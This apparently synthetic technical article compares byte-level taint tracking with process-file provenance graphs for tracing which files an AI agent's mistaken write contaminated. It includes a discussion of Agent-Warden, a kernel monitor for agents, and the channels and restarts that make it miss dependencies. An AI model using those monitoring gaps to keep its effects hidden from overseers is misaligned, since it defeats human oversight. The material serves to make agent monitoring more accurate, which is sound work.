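# Byte-level taint tracking and process-file provenance graphs: how precisely each attributes an agent's effects

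## What it means for an output to be contaminated

Byte-level taint tracking and process-file provenance graphs are two methods for tracing where data on a computer came from and where it went. Security investigators use both to reconstruct break-ins. The methods are also useful for tracing the effects of AI agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on a person's behalf. When an agent writes something wrong to disk, somebody has to find out which later files the mistake reached.

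Such mistakes are common enough to plan for. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that tests language models on long editing jobs in 52 professional domains. The frontier models of April 2026 degraded 25% of document content after 20 interactions. Their errors were sparse but severe, and came without warning. Sparse errors complicate an investigation because much of the data in the damaged file is still correct.

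The agent's own log may not help much. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that scripts an agent generates and child processes it starts can touch files without appearing in the application's trace. Investigators therefore look at the operating system and the programs running on it.

A process is a running program with its own memory. A file is a sequence of bytes on disk. To access the disk, a process must make a system call, a request such as "read" or "write" that the operating system carries out and can log. Provenance is the history of a piece of data. *PROV-DM* (Belhajjame, B'Far and colleagues, 2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines it as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing the data.

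A provenance graph represents that history as nodes and arrows. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes each event by the subject that acted, the object it acted on, the time and the operation. Subjects and objects become nodes, and events become arrows between them. In a process-file graph, every process and every file is a single node, whatever its size. To learn what a suspicious file affected, the investigator tracks forward from its node and collects every node that depends on it.

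Byte-level taint tracking works inside the process. The tracker tags a byte with its source and copies the tag whenever a program instruction moves the byte or combines it with others.

Both methods address the same question. Given one write by an agent, which later outputs did that write change?

### One wrong exchange rate

Suppose an agent maintains rates.csv, a 4,000-byte file of 100 exchange rates. The euro rate should be 1.084200, but the agent transposes two digits and overwrites the rate's 8 bytes with 1.804200. The other 3,992 bytes are correct.

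A report program has been running on the same machine for weeks. It first writes an entry to audit.log. Then it reads rates.csv and customers.csv, and after that it writes four files:

- invoice_eur, with amounts that the program converts at the euro rate
- invoice_usd, with amounts that it converts at the dollar rate, which sits in another row of rates.csv
- labels.txt, with names and addresses from customers.csv and nothing else
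- status.txt, with one fixed word. The program compares the euro rate with a limit of 1.500000 and writes "normal" if the rate is below it and "high" if it is above. Both words are constants in the program's code.

The contaminated outputs are invoice_eur and status.txt. The invoice has wrong amounts, and the status file has the word "high" where the correct rate would have produced "normal". The others are unaffected because the program wrote audit.log before it read any rates, the dollar invoice uses bytes that the agent did not change, and the labels use no rates.

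That answer uses a counterfactual definition, under which an output is contaminated if it would have been different had the agent not made the write, all else being equal. Let O(r) be the content of an output file when the euro field holds r and everything else is unchanged. If r₀ = 1.084200 is the correct rate and r₁ = 1.804200 is the rate the agent wrote, the file is contaminated exactly when O(r₁) ≠ O(r₀).

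"All else being equal" means that the clock, customers.csv, the program, and whatever the program already had in memory are the same in both runs. If the clock could differ and invoice_usd included the time of printing, the two runs would produce different files even with the same euro rate, and the difference would have nothing to do with the agent. The definition also treats each file as one output, so invoice_eur counts as contaminated even though the customers' names in it are right.

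An obvious way to apply the definition is to restore the correct rate, run the program again and compare the files. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) discusses the general form of this option, in which anyone who keeps the program and its inputs can vary the inputs and rerun it to see what changes. Cheney objects that the computing environment is in some sense an input too, and that nobody can feasibly record all of it. The problem is worse for a program that has been running for weeks, because its memory depends on everything it has handled in that time. Trackers exist largely because a program so often can't be rerun under the same conditions.

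### Precision and recall

A tracker reports a false dependency when it links the agent's write to an output that the write did not affect, and it misses a dependency when it fails to report a real effect. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) notes that, in security, missing events can hide an important flow of information and incorrect provenance can implicate an innocent process. When someone cleans up after an agent, a false dependency makes them discard or recheck a good file, and a missed one leaves a bad file in use.

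Two ratios measure these errors. Let C be the set of contaminated outputs and R the set of outputs that the tracker reports. Then:

precision = |R ∩ C| / |R|

recall = |R ∩ C| / |C|

Precision is the share of reported outputs that are contaminated, and false dependencies lower it. Recall is the share of contaminated outputs that the tracker reports, and missed dependencies lower it. In the example, C contains two of the five output files. A tool that reported all five would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/5. A tool that reported only status.txt would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Neither ratio means much without the other, since a tool can get full recall by reporting every file on the disk.

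### Derivation, dependence and actual change

Much of the disagreement between trackers arises because people use phrases such as "came from" and "was affected by" for at least three different relations between an input and an output.

*Derivation* holds when the output contains bytes that the program copied or calculated from the input. *Dependence* holds when the output could change if the input changed. For the euro field, this means that O(r) ≠ O(r₁) for some rate r. *Actual change*, which is what contamination means, holds when this particular write changed the output. For the 8 bytes of the euro rate, the results for the five files are as follows.

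| Output | Contains bytes derived from the euro rate | Could change if the euro rate changed | Did change because of the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| audit.log | no | no | no |
| invoice_eur | yes | yes | yes |
| invoice_usd | no | no | no |
| labels.txt | no | no | no |
| status.txt | no | yes | yes |

The row for status.txt separates derivation from the other two relations. The program used the euro rate only to choose between two ready-made words, and it did not copy or calculate any part of "high" from the rate's digits. Programmers call this kind of influence control flow, where data affects which instructions run, as opposed to data flow, where the program copies the data or computes with it.

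Dependence and actual change agree in the table only because the agent's error was large. If the agent had written 1.094200, the rate would have stayed below the limit and status.txt would have read "normal" with or without the error. The file would still depend on the euro rate, since a larger error would change the word, but this write would not have contaminated it.

An output can also derive from the agent's bytes even if different bytes would have produced the same output. Suppose no euro customer owes anything this month. The program still multiplies each balance by the wrong rate, so every zero on the invoice derives from the agent's bytes. The invoice is nevertheless correct, because zero times any rate is zero.

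So derivation neither implies actual change nor follows from it. Dependence does follow from actual change, because if the write changed an output, the correct rate r₀ is a rate that would make that output different. The dependent outputs therefore include every contaminated one, and sometimes others. A tracker that found exactly the dependent outputs would have full recall, and in the case of the smaller error its precision would be 1/2.

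Dependence also varies with how much of the input counts as one unit. If the unit is the whole of rates.csv, invoice_usd depends on it too, since some change in the file would alter the dollar amounts. Even a perfect account of dependence would then list three files when only two are contaminated. This false dependency comes from the size of the unit, not from a tracking error. The table assumes that the 8 bytes always hold a well-formed number, since a stray comma or line break there could change how the program reads other rows.

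Defining contamination as actual change has its own complication when there are two errors. Suppose a version of the program writes "high" if either the euro rate or the dollar rate exceeds the limit, and an agent has wrongly pushed both above it in separate writes. Undoing either write alone leaves the word unchanged, so by the definition above neither write on its own contaminated status.txt, though the pair did. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) proposes a definition of cause meant to improve on plain counterfactual dependence, an idea it traces back to Hume. Under this definition, which Cheney restates for provenance graphs, the investigator may also alter other variables during the test. If the investigator resets the dollar rate to its correct value, the euro write alone decides the word, so it counts as an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so does the dollar write.

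That seems closer to ordinary judgement, but deciding whether something is an actual cause in this sense is NP-hard even when every variable is either true or false, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Cheney concludes that following every link in a provenance graph gives a safe but possibly very inaccurate over-approximation of the actual causes. The simpler counterfactual test is enough for a single write, but it probably makes sense to test several writes as a set, since someone undoing an agent's work will usually want to undo all of its errors.

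### What can be computed about dependence

Dependence has a fairly complete theory, at least for databases. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) aims to help a user who sees a wrong value in a query result find which parts of the input could be responsible. In its opening example, a table of proteins contains a molecular weight of −700, and a query that averages weights by chemical reaction returns a negative average. That average depends on the weights that went into it and on the identifier fields that the query compared to select them, because changing one of those fields would also change the average. It does not depend on the proteins' names.

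The method gives each part of the input a label, called a colour. Two inputs are "equal except at c" if they differ only in parts labelled c. A way of passing labels from input to output is *dependency-correct* if, for every label c, any two inputs that are equal except at c produce outputs that are also equal except at c. This guarantees that if a part of the output does not carry c, changing the input at c cannot alter it. A part that does carry c may or may not change. *Provenance Traces* (2008) compares this property to non-interference, the requirement in computer security that secret inputs have no influence on public outputs.

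This differs from recording where a value was copied from, which database researchers call where-provenance. The average weight in the protein example has no where-provenance, because the query calculated it, yet it depends on many fields. According to *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (2013), dependency information cannot be recovered from where-provenance, or even from a record of the expression that produced each value, so even a complete log of copies and calculations does not establish what could have changed. The paper adds that neither where-provenance nor the record of expressions can be recovered from dependency information.

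Putting every input label on every part of the output satisfies dependency-correctness but gives the user no information. The useful goal is a *minimal* labelling, from which no label can be removed without breaking correctness. Cheney and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns y when x is 0 and x + 1 otherwise. If x is 0, the result needs the labels of both x and y. Otherwise, it needs only the label of x, since changing y alone would not change the result.

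No algorithm can find minimal labels for every query. The proof takes two queries, e and e′, over the same table x, adds a fresh input y that is either true or false, and builds the combined query "e(x) equals e′(x), or y". This query is true whenever y is true, so it is constant exactly when e and e′ agree on every possible table. A constant result needs no label, and a result that varies needs at least one, so an algorithm that found minimal labels could be used to decide whether e and e′ always agree. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide this.

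Using a weaker language helps only partly. For plain true-or-false expressions, equivalence is decidable, but finding the minimal labels is still intractable. A labelling is minimal if it cannot be trimmed further, so two different labellings could both be minimal. Cheney and colleagues conjecture that the minimal labelling is unique, but this remains open.

The euro example is still tractable. Seven digits allow ten million possible rates, and someone could run the program on each of them, provided that it always finished. The theorem, by contrast, is about queries in general, over tables of any size.

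Instead of the minimum, the paper offers a set of rules for passing labels along as the query runs. Constants have no labels. A sum takes the labels of everything added. The result of an "if" takes the labels of both the condition and the branch that ran. This last rule gives the right outcome for status.txt, because the word "high" has no label of its own but takes the euro rate's label from the comparison.

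Cheney and colleagues prove that their rules are dependency-correct for every query in the language, but the rules are not minimal. If a query subtracts a table from itself, the result is always empty but keeps the table's labels, so a query padded with enough such subtractions would appear to depend on the entire database. They judge the results reasonably accurate for queries that occur in practice, based on a prototype and small examples. They had not tried the prototype on large datasets.

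The guarantee also depends on the query language. Its queries always finish and have no side effects, which justifies dropping the labels of an unused intermediate value. The report program writes files, keeps state in memory for weeks and may contain loops that never end, so the correctness proof does not cover it. The impossibility result still applies, because a general-purpose programming language can express the same queries, so finding minimal labels for its programs is at least as hard.

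## How a process-file graph marks contaminated files

A process-file graph is built from a log of system calls. When a process reads a file, the recorder draws an arrow from the file to the process, because data moves in that direction. When a process writes to a file, the arrow runs from the process to the file. When one process starts another, the arrow runs from the parent to the child. Every arrow has a timestamp.

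To track forward, an investigator marks the faulty file's node and passes the mark along the arrows. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked, a file that a marked process writes to becomes marked, and a child process starts with its parent's mark.

Each event in the graph is an arrow (u, v, t) from node u to node v at time t. Li and colleagues link two events, (u₁, v₁, t₁) and (u₂, v₂, t₂), if v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂, meaning that the second event starts at the node where the first ended and happens later. Two events can meet this condition even if neither influenced the other, so Li and colleagues expect these graphs to produce more false dependencies than taint analysis.

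In the exchange-rate example, the log and the marks look like this:

| Time | System call | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent writes rates.csv | rates.csv |
| 2 | report program writes audit.log | nothing |
| 3 | report program reads rates.csv | report program |
| 4 | report program reads customers.csv | nothing |
| 5 | report program writes invoice_eur | invoice_eur |
| 6 | report program writes invoice_usd | invoice_usd |
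| 7 | report program writes labels.txt | labels.txt |
| 8 | report program writes status.txt | status.txt |

The graph flags four output files, two of which, invoice_eur and status.txt, are contaminated. Its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/2, or 100%. It leaves out audit.log because the program wrote that entry before it read any rates. It correctly flags status.txt even though no digit of the rate ended up in the file. The graph doesn't track what the program does with its input, so it flags the file whether the program copied the rate or only compared it with a limit.

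Precision gets worse as the program keeps running. In its next round, it adds another entry to audit.log. The process is already marked by then, so the graph flags five files and precision falls to 2/5. Correcting the rate doesn't help much either. The process may still hold the old value in memory, and nothing in the log can rule that out, so the graph must keep the process marked and mark every file it writes from then on. *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks across a company's network, calls this problem dependency explosion, in which each input to a long-running process counts as a cause of every later output. One remedy is to split the process into execution units, such as one for each request it handles.

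### Recording the events

King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* describes BackTracker, a 2003 tool that uses the same kind of graph in the opposite direction. An administrator starts from a suspicious file, and BackTracker reads the log from end to beginning. Each node in the graph has a time threshold, and only events before that time can add further nodes. Starting from status.txt at time 8, BackTracker would add the report program, then customers.csv and rates.csv, and then the agent.

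King and Chen tested the process-file graph on a honeypot, a machine deliberately left open to attack. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events. The graph leading back from a modified login program had 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, which was still too much to read. Filtering reduced it to 24 objects and 28 events. One of the files they filtered out was the command history. Every shell (the program that runs typed commands) reads this file when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so each session depends on all the earlier ones. King and Chen regard such links as true dependencies and hide them only because they clutter the graph.

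They warn that such a filter can hide a vital link. That risk seems acceptable to an investigator tracing how an intruder got in, who can restore the links and look again. It is harder to accept for someone who needs a complete list of damaged files, because each hidden link may be a missed dependency.

BackTracker also focuses on what King and Chen call high-control events, such as changing a file's contents or starting a process. It leaves out many low-control events, such as the appearance of a new name in a directory, because otherwise any process that listed a shared temporary directory would depend on every process that had ever created a file there. King and Chen argue that an intruder can hardly accomplish anything through low-control events alone. This argument is weaker for an agent's mistakes, because nobody chose them for their effectiveness. For example, an agent might leave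 a stray file in a folder whose files another program counts every night. The count would be wrong even though that program never opened the stray file.

The recorder may also miss some relevant system calls. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) presented Linux Provenance Modules, which records events inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux already had security hooks, points in the kernel's code where a security policy can allow or refuse an operation. Bates and colleagues put a provenance hook directly behind each of them, more than 170 in all.

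Bates and colleagues base their argument for completeness on earlier work by other researchers, who verified that a security hook precedes every sensitive operation on the kernel's files, messages, shared memory and similar objects. A provenance hook placed directly after each security hook lies on the same paths, so no such operation can bypass it. Bates and colleagues did not formally verify their own system, and the argument covers only operations that pass through the kernel, not what a program does with data in its own memory.

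Their main recorder also gives a file a new version number at every write. Without versions, a program that reads a file and then updates it would create a loop, in which the file and the process depend on each other.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, a recorder that versions processes as well. It creates a new version of a node whenever that node receives data, so the graph records the order of events. In the example, audit.log would be linked to a version of the report program that had not yet read rates.csv, and the four later files would be linked to versions that had.

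Two members of the CamFlow team had worked on Linux Provenance Modules or on PASS, an older recorder, both of which their teams had stopped updating for new Linux releases. CamFlow changed 9 of the kernel's existing files, compared with 74 for Linux Provenance Modules. CamFlow can also restrict its log to objects that have received data, directly or indirectly, from a chosen source. Pasquier and colleagues note that this is suitable for tracing where data went but may not be for tracing where it came from. Investigating an agent's write means tracing where data went, so the smaller log should be enough if someone chose the source before the write.

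### Agent-Warden

Agent-Warden, the monitor that Cui and colleagues built for language-model agents, makes that choice in advance by marking the agent's own process at the start. It runs on eBPF, a Linux facility for attaching small, pre-checked programs to events in the kernel. It has four rules:

- A child process inherits its parent's mark, and a process that loads a new program keeps the mark it has.
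- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A marked file marks any process that reads it.
- A marked child process that exits marks its parent.

The rules for reading and writing apply only after the call succeeds and transfers at least one byte. A renamed file keeps its mark because the mark is attached to the file rather than to its name.

Cui and colleagues also express the rules as an equation. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones with one entry for every process and file, where 1 means marked. Each event has a matrix C with a single 1, in the row of the node that the arrow leaves and the column of the node where it arrives. The new marks are

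τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here ∨ means "or", applied entry by entry, and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" replacing multiplication and "or" replacing addition. The product has a 1 at the arrow's destination if the arrow's origin has a mark, and zeros everywhere else.

With the nodes in the order agent, rates.csv, report program, invoice_usd, the row starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). The agent's write turns it into (1, 1, 0, 0), the program's read into (1, 1, 1, 0), and the program's write into (1, 1, 1, 1). The real system changes one entry for each event instead of building matrices, which takes about the same time however many files there are.

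In the equation, the new row always includes the old one, so no event removes a mark, and rates.csv would keep its mark even after someone corrected the rate in place. The mark is a single bit that means "connected with the agent", so rates.csv would have received it even if the agent had entered the right rate. The marks alone therefore don't identify which outputs a particular write changed. To narrow those down, an investigator would have to go back to the individual arrows, which Agent-Warden sends to a separate program that assembles the graph.

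Cui and colleagues ran their test on a prepared task with a known chain of events. An agent started a script, the script wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed the file. A monitoring script unrelated to the agent then started a program that read the renamed file. For comparison, they recorded the same task with Langfuse, a platform that logs the model and tool calls an agent application reports.

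The Langfuse trace did not connect the agent with the later reader. Cui and colleagues attribute this to how far the application's logging reached, since Langfuse can connect separate programs if they pass an identifier along. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two ways of storing marks and two machines. In one recorded workload, it also linked a read that happened tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended.

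This is good evidence that the rules work as designed and that marks survive a rename and a delay, but it doesn't give a rate of false dependencies. The researchers checked each graph for the links they expected, and a tool that marked every file on the machine would have produced those links too. Measuring precision would have required including unaffected outputs in the task and counting how many were marked.

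Marking contaminated files increased running time by an average of only 0.2% to 3.5% on a synthetic workload that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. The 0.2% increase, on a desktop-class processor, is hard to distinguish from zero because the spread between measurements was larger than the increase. On a smaller ARM processor, running time rose by 3.5% with both ways of storing marks.

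### Where the false dependencies come from

Suppose a program reads m files and then writes n files. Every output comes after every input, so the graph allows m × n input-output links, whatever the program did in between. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with mogrify, a tool that converts images from one format to another. If it converts two images, the graph has four links from inputs to outputs, but only two are real.

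In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, Stamatogiannakis, Groth and Bos (2014) use the example of a program that reads N text files and writes a capitalised copy of each. They say that systems which treat the program as a black box would produce N × N links, when only N are correct. For 100 files, that is 10,000 links, 9,900 of them false. If an agent had damaged one of the 100 inputs, the graph would mark all 100 copies as contaminated when only one came from the damaged file, so precision would be 1%.

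A tracker that takes time order into account could do somewhat better, because the program handles one file at a time. If each copy reaches the disk before the program opens the next input, copy k can depend only on the first k inputs. That gives N(N + 1)/2 links in total, or 5,050 for 100 files. The graph would still flag every copy if the damaged file came first, but would flag only the copy of that file if it came last.

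Some links that look superfluous reflect a real dependence. In another experiment, Stamatogiannakis and colleagues searched four fables for lines containing the word "lion". Only two contain it, so the output has text from two files, but tools that trace system calls would link it to all four. The extra links are wrong as claims about derivation, but the output does depend on the other two fables, since a lion in either would have added a line. If one of those two had no lion because an agent had wrongly changed "lion" to "tiger", the output would be missing a line, and the graph would correctly mark the output as contaminated.

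The links that really are false have three separate causes.

The graph represents the whole process as one node, which explains the result for labels.txt. The report program had data from rates.csv and customers.csv in memory at the same time but used only the customer data for the labels. The log records the process's inputs and outputs, but not which input went into which output. In *Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture*, Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues (2016) compare methods and list "many" false positives for system-call tracing, which they attribute to bad guesses about what happens inside a black box.

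The graph represents each file as one node, which is why it wrongly flags invoice_usd. Even perfect tracking inside the process would still flag invoice_usd if all of rates.csv counted as one unit, so precision would reach only 2/3.

Tracking only the files more finely would not change which outputs are marked in this example. The report program reads all of rates.csv, including the 8 wrong bytes, so the process would still receive a mark and pass it to all four outputs. Removing both false dependencies requires finer tracking of both the file and the process. Finer file tracking would help on its own only with a program that reads just the dollar row. King and Chen mention blocks of a file as a possible smaller unit, but a common block size is 4,096 bytes, which would hold all of rates.csv.

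**A marked child process marks its parent when it exits.** Suppose a maintenance script starts a small program that counts the rows in rates.csv, a marked file. Reading the file marks the program, and the program's exit marks the script. When the script then writes disk_usage.txt, that file is marked too, although its contents don't depend on rates.csv. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule produces false positives when the parent doesn't use what the child produced.

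The exit rule was chosen because agents often work through short-lived helper processes, and the rule keeps those helpers connected to the rest of the agent's activity. Information can also pass from a process to its parent when the process exits. The parent receives a small number, the exit status, which scripts routinely use to decide what to do next. If the row-counting program had signalled an error and the script had written a different report as a result, the exit rule would have caught a true dependency.

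A more serious problem arises when the original parent has already exited. Linux then assigns the child to a substitute parent, which may be systemd, the process that starts and supervises most services on many Linux machines. Cui and colleagues say that the exit rule can occasionally connect the child to this substitute, and they leave a solution to later work. If systemd were marked this way, every service it started afterwards would inherit a mark under the rule for new processes. Their evaluation did not measure how often this happens.

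### When recall is complete

A process-file graph has full recall if the recorder logs every step. If the agent's write changed what a program later wrote, the influence must have travelled through a chain of processes and files, with each step later than the one before. The mark follows the same chain to the output, unless even one step went unrecorded.

Recorders differ in how much they cover. CamFlow includes network packets and memory shared between processes. The kernel doesn't log individual reads and writes of shared memory, so Pasquier and colleagues assume that anything entering or leaving a process may also have entered or left the memory it shares. This helps avoid missing real dependencies but adds false ones.

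Agent-Warden covers less. According to Cui and colleagues, it observes the ordinary calls for starting processes and for reading, writing and renaming regular files, but not some other ways of accessing files or most direct channels between processes. Suppose the report program received the rates from a separate, continuously running service through an unobserved channel instead of opening rates.csv itself. The graph would mark the service but not the report program, so it would flag none of the four files and recall would drop from 100% to zero.

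Agent-Warden can also lose a file's mark, because it keeps the mark in memory. The mark disappears if the machine restarts or if the kernel clears its record of the file to free memory. A program that read the wrong rates after a restart would not receive a mark from the file. For mistakes that sit on disk for weeks, this may matter more than the unobserved channels. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks on disk with the files, which would add some overhead.

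Even a recorder that observed every channel could miss a file contaminated by a skipped write, because a file is marked only when something writes to it. Suppose the report program replaced status.txt only when the euro rate was below the limit, and otherwise kept the previous day's file. The agent's wrong rate would make the program skip the write. The file would then be out of date because of the agent's mistake, and so contaminated under the counterfactual definition, but the log would contain no event to mark it.

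## How byte-level taint tracking follows data through memory

The process-file graph wrongly flags labels.txt and invoice_usd because its log doesn't show which input went into which output. Byte-level taint tracking supplies that information by following the data through the program between the read and the write.

*libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) introduces a library for building such trackers. It works on ordinary compiled programs without their source code. The developer chooses the sources, where data receives tags, and the sinks, where the tracker checks or logs those tags. The library carries the tags from sources to sinks.

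### Tags for memory and registers

The tags sit in a separate region called shadow memory. Every byte of the program's memory has a tag there, and the tracker can calculate the tag's location from the byte's address. With one-bit tags, eight neighbouring bytes share one byte of shadow memory. The tag for address a is bit number (a mod 8) of shadow byte ⌊a/8⌋. Kemerlis and colleagues wrote libdft for 32-bit Linux, where a program can usually address 3 GB, so the shadow memory takes up 384 MB of address space.

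A program also keeps data in registers, the small storage slots the processor uses for calculations. The processors that libdft supports have eight general-purpose registers of four bytes each. libdft keeps a tag for every byte of every register, with a separate set of tags for each thread, since a program can run several sequences of instructions at once.

Kemerlis and colleagues considered tagging units both larger and smaller than a byte. If one tag covered a whole 4,096-byte page of memory, moving a single tagged byte into a page would tag the other 4,095 as well. The same kind of error occurs in the process-file graph, which treats a whole process as one unit. Tagging every bit would be more exact, but each register would need 32 tags, and even the rules for addition would become complicated. A byte is also the smallest piece of memory that most processors can address.

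Whenever an instruction moves or combines data, libdft has to update the tags. It uses Pin, an Intel tool for dynamic binary instrumentation, which adds instructions to a program while it runs. Just before a stretch of code runs for the first time, libdft inspects it and chooses a tag update for each instruction. Pin then produces a new version of the code, with the updates placed before the original instructions, and keeps it for reuse. The updates run every time the code does, which can slow a program several-fold. According to Intel, a tool built on Pin runs in the same address space as the program, so it can access all of the program's data.

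### The propagation rules

Four rules cover most instructions:

- A copy gives the destination the tags of the source, replacing any tags it had before.
- Arithmetic gives the result the tags of both operands.
- Constants in the program's code have no tags. Adding a constant to a tagged number leaves the tags as they were, and overwriting the number with a constant removes them.
- An instruction that always produces zero, such as subtracting a register from itself, removes the register's tags.

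The last rule is an exception to the arithmetic rule because compilers routinely clear registers this way. It avoids the simplest version of the false dependency that Cheney and colleagues' rules produce when a query subtracts a table from itself.

System calls can overwrite memory too. For example, when a program requests the time, the operating system writes it into the program's memory, possibly over tagged data. libdft therefore removes the tags from any memory that a system call fills, unless the tracker's builder has marked that call as a source. Old tags may survive certain device-control calls, because libdft can't reliably determine where those calls write.

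As an example of these rules, suppose the report program reads the euro rate from bytes 1,208 to 1,215 of rates.csv, and each byte's tag is its position in the file. The program converts the characters 1.804200 into a whole number of millionths and multiplies a customer's balance of 200 by the result. A, B and C are registers.

| Instruction | Value afterwards | Tags afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the character "1" from memory to A | A holds the code for "1" | 1208 |
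| Subtract the constant 48 from A | A = 1 | 1208 |
| Copy A to B | B = 1 | 1208 |
| Multiply B by the constant 10 | B = 10 | 1208 |
| Copy the character "8" from memory to A | A holds the code for "8" | 1210 |
| Subtract the constant 48 from A | A = 8 | 1210 |
| Add A to B | B = 18 | 1208, 1210 |
| Repeat for the other five digits | B = 1,804,200 | 1208, 1210–1215 |
| Copy the balance from memory to C | C = 200 | none |
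| Multiply C by B | C = 360,840,000 | 1208, 1210–1215 |
| Set B to zero | B = 0 | none |

The table shows one list of tags per register, although libdft would keep separate tags for each of the register's four bytes. The balance has no tags because it comes from customers.csv, which is not a taint source here.

Position 1209 is missing from the result because it holds the decimal point, which the program never uses in a calculation. The program only compares it with a known character to skip it, and comparisons don't pass on tags under these rules.

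The program converts 360,840,000 back into text and writes 360.84 on the invoice. It computes each digit by dividing the tagged number, so each digit carries all seven tags. When the program reaches the dollar rate, B is empty, so a dollar amount receives only the positions of the dollar digits. This lets the tracker separate two invoices that came from the same file and passed through the same registers.

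The example works partly because the program uses whole numbers. libdft keeps no tags for the registers that handle floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals, and it removes the tags at the destination when a result moves from one of these registers to ordinary memory. If the report program did its conversion in floating point, as many programs would, libdft would lose the euro rate's tags and miss invoice_eur altogether. The developer tosanjay moved libdft's rules to a different instrumentation framework in *libdft-dr*, and notes that neither the new version nor its predecessor tracks the floating-point loops that take up most of the time in decoding images. The results for the example below assume whole-number arithmetic, or a tracker that has rules for floating point.

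### What a tag can record

libdft offers tags of two sizes. A one-bit tag records only whether a byte derives from the chosen source. An eight-bit tag gives each of eight sources a bit of its own, called a colour, and the tracker combines two tags by switching on every bit that is on in either. Eight colours would let an investigator distinguish eight writes by an agent, but an agent that edits files all day will make many more than that.

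*CloudFence*, by Pappas, Kemerlis and colleagues, needs far more tags because it is designed to give each user of a cloud service a separate one. It stores a 32-bit tag for every byte, which allows about four billion values. When data with two different tags mixes, CloudFence creates a new tag and records the two it came from, so anyone can trace a combined tag back to the original ones. Trail of Bits' *PolyTracker* uses a similar structure, a "taint forest" in which each combined tag points to its parents.

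DataTracker, which Stamatogiannakis and colleagues built on a modified libdft, records the most detail. Its tag is a set of pairs, {⟨file₀, offset₀⟩, ⟨file₁, offset₁⟩, …}, each identifying one byte of one file. The operating system reuses a closed file's number for the next file the program opens, so DataTracker assigns its own file numbers and never reuses them during a run. It can therefore still identify the source of data that stays in memory after the program closes the file.

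| Tag | Space for the tag on one byte | What it can establish about an output byte |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 bit | Whether it derives from the chosen source |
| Eight colours | 1 byte | Which of eight sources it derives from |
| CloudFence's number | 4 bytes, plus the records of combined tags | Which users' data went into it |
| DataTracker's set | 8 bytes for each pair | Which bytes of which files went into it |

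For agent errors, large tags have an important advantage over one-bit tags, which require someone to choose the source before the program runs, when nobody knows yet that the euro rate is wrong. With DataTracker's pairs, the tracker can tag everything the program reads. If someone discovers the error a week later, the investigator can search the log for output bytes that derive from positions 1,208 to 1,215 of rates.csv.

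These sets can take up a lot of memory when a program combines many inputs. libdft-dr saves memory by storing each distinct set once and giving each byte a 32-bit number that refers to its set.

### From a read to a log entry

When a program reads a file, DataTracker lets the operating system finish the call and then tags the bytes that have arrived. If n bytes from position p of file f arrive at memory address b, it sets

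tags[b + i] ← ⟨f, p + i⟩ for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

If the report program loads all of rates.csv at address 50,000, the byte at address 51,208 receives the pair ⟨rates.csv, 1208⟩. DataTracker handles memory-mapped files in much the same way.

The tracker uses rules of thumb to skip tagging files whose contents are unlikely to reach the output, such as shared libraries and icons. This is a small risk for someone looking for damage, because a data file skipped by mistake would leave no trace in the log.

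When the program writes, DataTracker looks up the tags of the outgoing bytes and logs them. Logging every byte separately would make the logs enormous, so DataTracker logs a run of output bytes as a single range if the run has the same sequence of tags as a run of input bytes, as happens in plain copying, or if all its bytes have the same tag.

The log therefore records more than the names of the affected files. For invoice_eur, it would link the amounts to the euro rate, and the customers' names to customers.csv, which would help whoever had to correct the invoice.

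### Keeping tags after the process ends

Shadow memory disappears when the process exits. Suppose a bookkeeping program reads invoice_eur the next day and adds its amounts to a ledger. The invoice on disk contains ordinary digits with no tags, so even if the bookkeeping program ran under its own tracker, that tracker could not trace the amounts back past the invoice file.

CloudFence solves this by opening a shadow file to hold the tags whenever a tracked program opens a file. A write puts the data in the original file and the tags at the corresponding position in the shadow file, and a later read brings both back into memory. Each tagged byte needs four bytes in the shadow file, but untagged stretches take up no disk space.

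Programs also pass data to each other directly, without a file. If both programs run under CloudFence, it sends compressed tags just ahead of the data. That would cover the case where Agent-Warden can't trace the data because the report program gets its rates from a separate service.

An investigator could instead join DataTracker's logs from successive runs. If one log connects bytes 300 to 305 of invoice_eur with the euro rate, and the next connects a ledger entry with those bytes, the ledger entry derives from the euro rate.

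Both approaches work only if positions in the file stay the same between the two programs. If someone opens the invoice in an untracked editor and inserts a line near the top, every later amount moves, while the shadow file and the log still refer to the old positions. The next program would then attach the euro rate's tags to the wrong text.

### DataTracker's tests

Stamatogiannakis and colleagues tested DataTracker on small programs whose correct results they could work out by reading the code. One was the search for lions in four fables. DataTracker recorded that the program had used all four files, but it linked the output only to the two that contained a lion. The output also depended on the other two files not containing one, but DataTracker missed this because a missing line has no bytes to tag.

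Another program supposedly extracted web addresses from a document but always wrote the same address. The researchers gave it a document that happened to contain that address. A process-file graph would link the output to the document, and so would a tool that compares file contents, because the address appears in both. DataTracker reported no link, because the address the program wrote was a constant in its code and had no tags.

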